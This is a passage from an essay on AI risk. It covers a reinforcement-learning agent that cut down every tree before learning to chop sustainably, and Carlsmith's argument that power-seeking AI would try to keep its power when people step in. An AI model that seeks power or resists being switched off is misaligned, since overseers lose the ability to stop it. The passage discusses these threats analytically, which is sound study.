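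Retraining may come too late to prevent harm. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. The agent kept learning throughout, but it usually learned to chop sustainably only after it had cut down every tree. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never grew back once all of them had been cut down.

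Carlsmith accepts that systems that don't seek power may cause a lot of harm, but argues that the harm is limited by the power they already have. They also won't try to keep that power when people step in, so people have a better chance of noticing the problem and stopping it. That seems right for the payment program, which its owners could switch off within the hour.

The argument that planning makes a wrong goal more dangerous is less convincing for anything that spreads by itself. Carlsmith mentions pathogens and computer viruses as the closest familiar comparison to power-seeking AI, and these are hard to contain even though they don't plan. The argument also assumes that people can stop the system without causing serious harm. A habit-driven program that runs a power grid wouldn't prevent its operators from switching it off, but they may hesitate if they have no other way to supply electricity.
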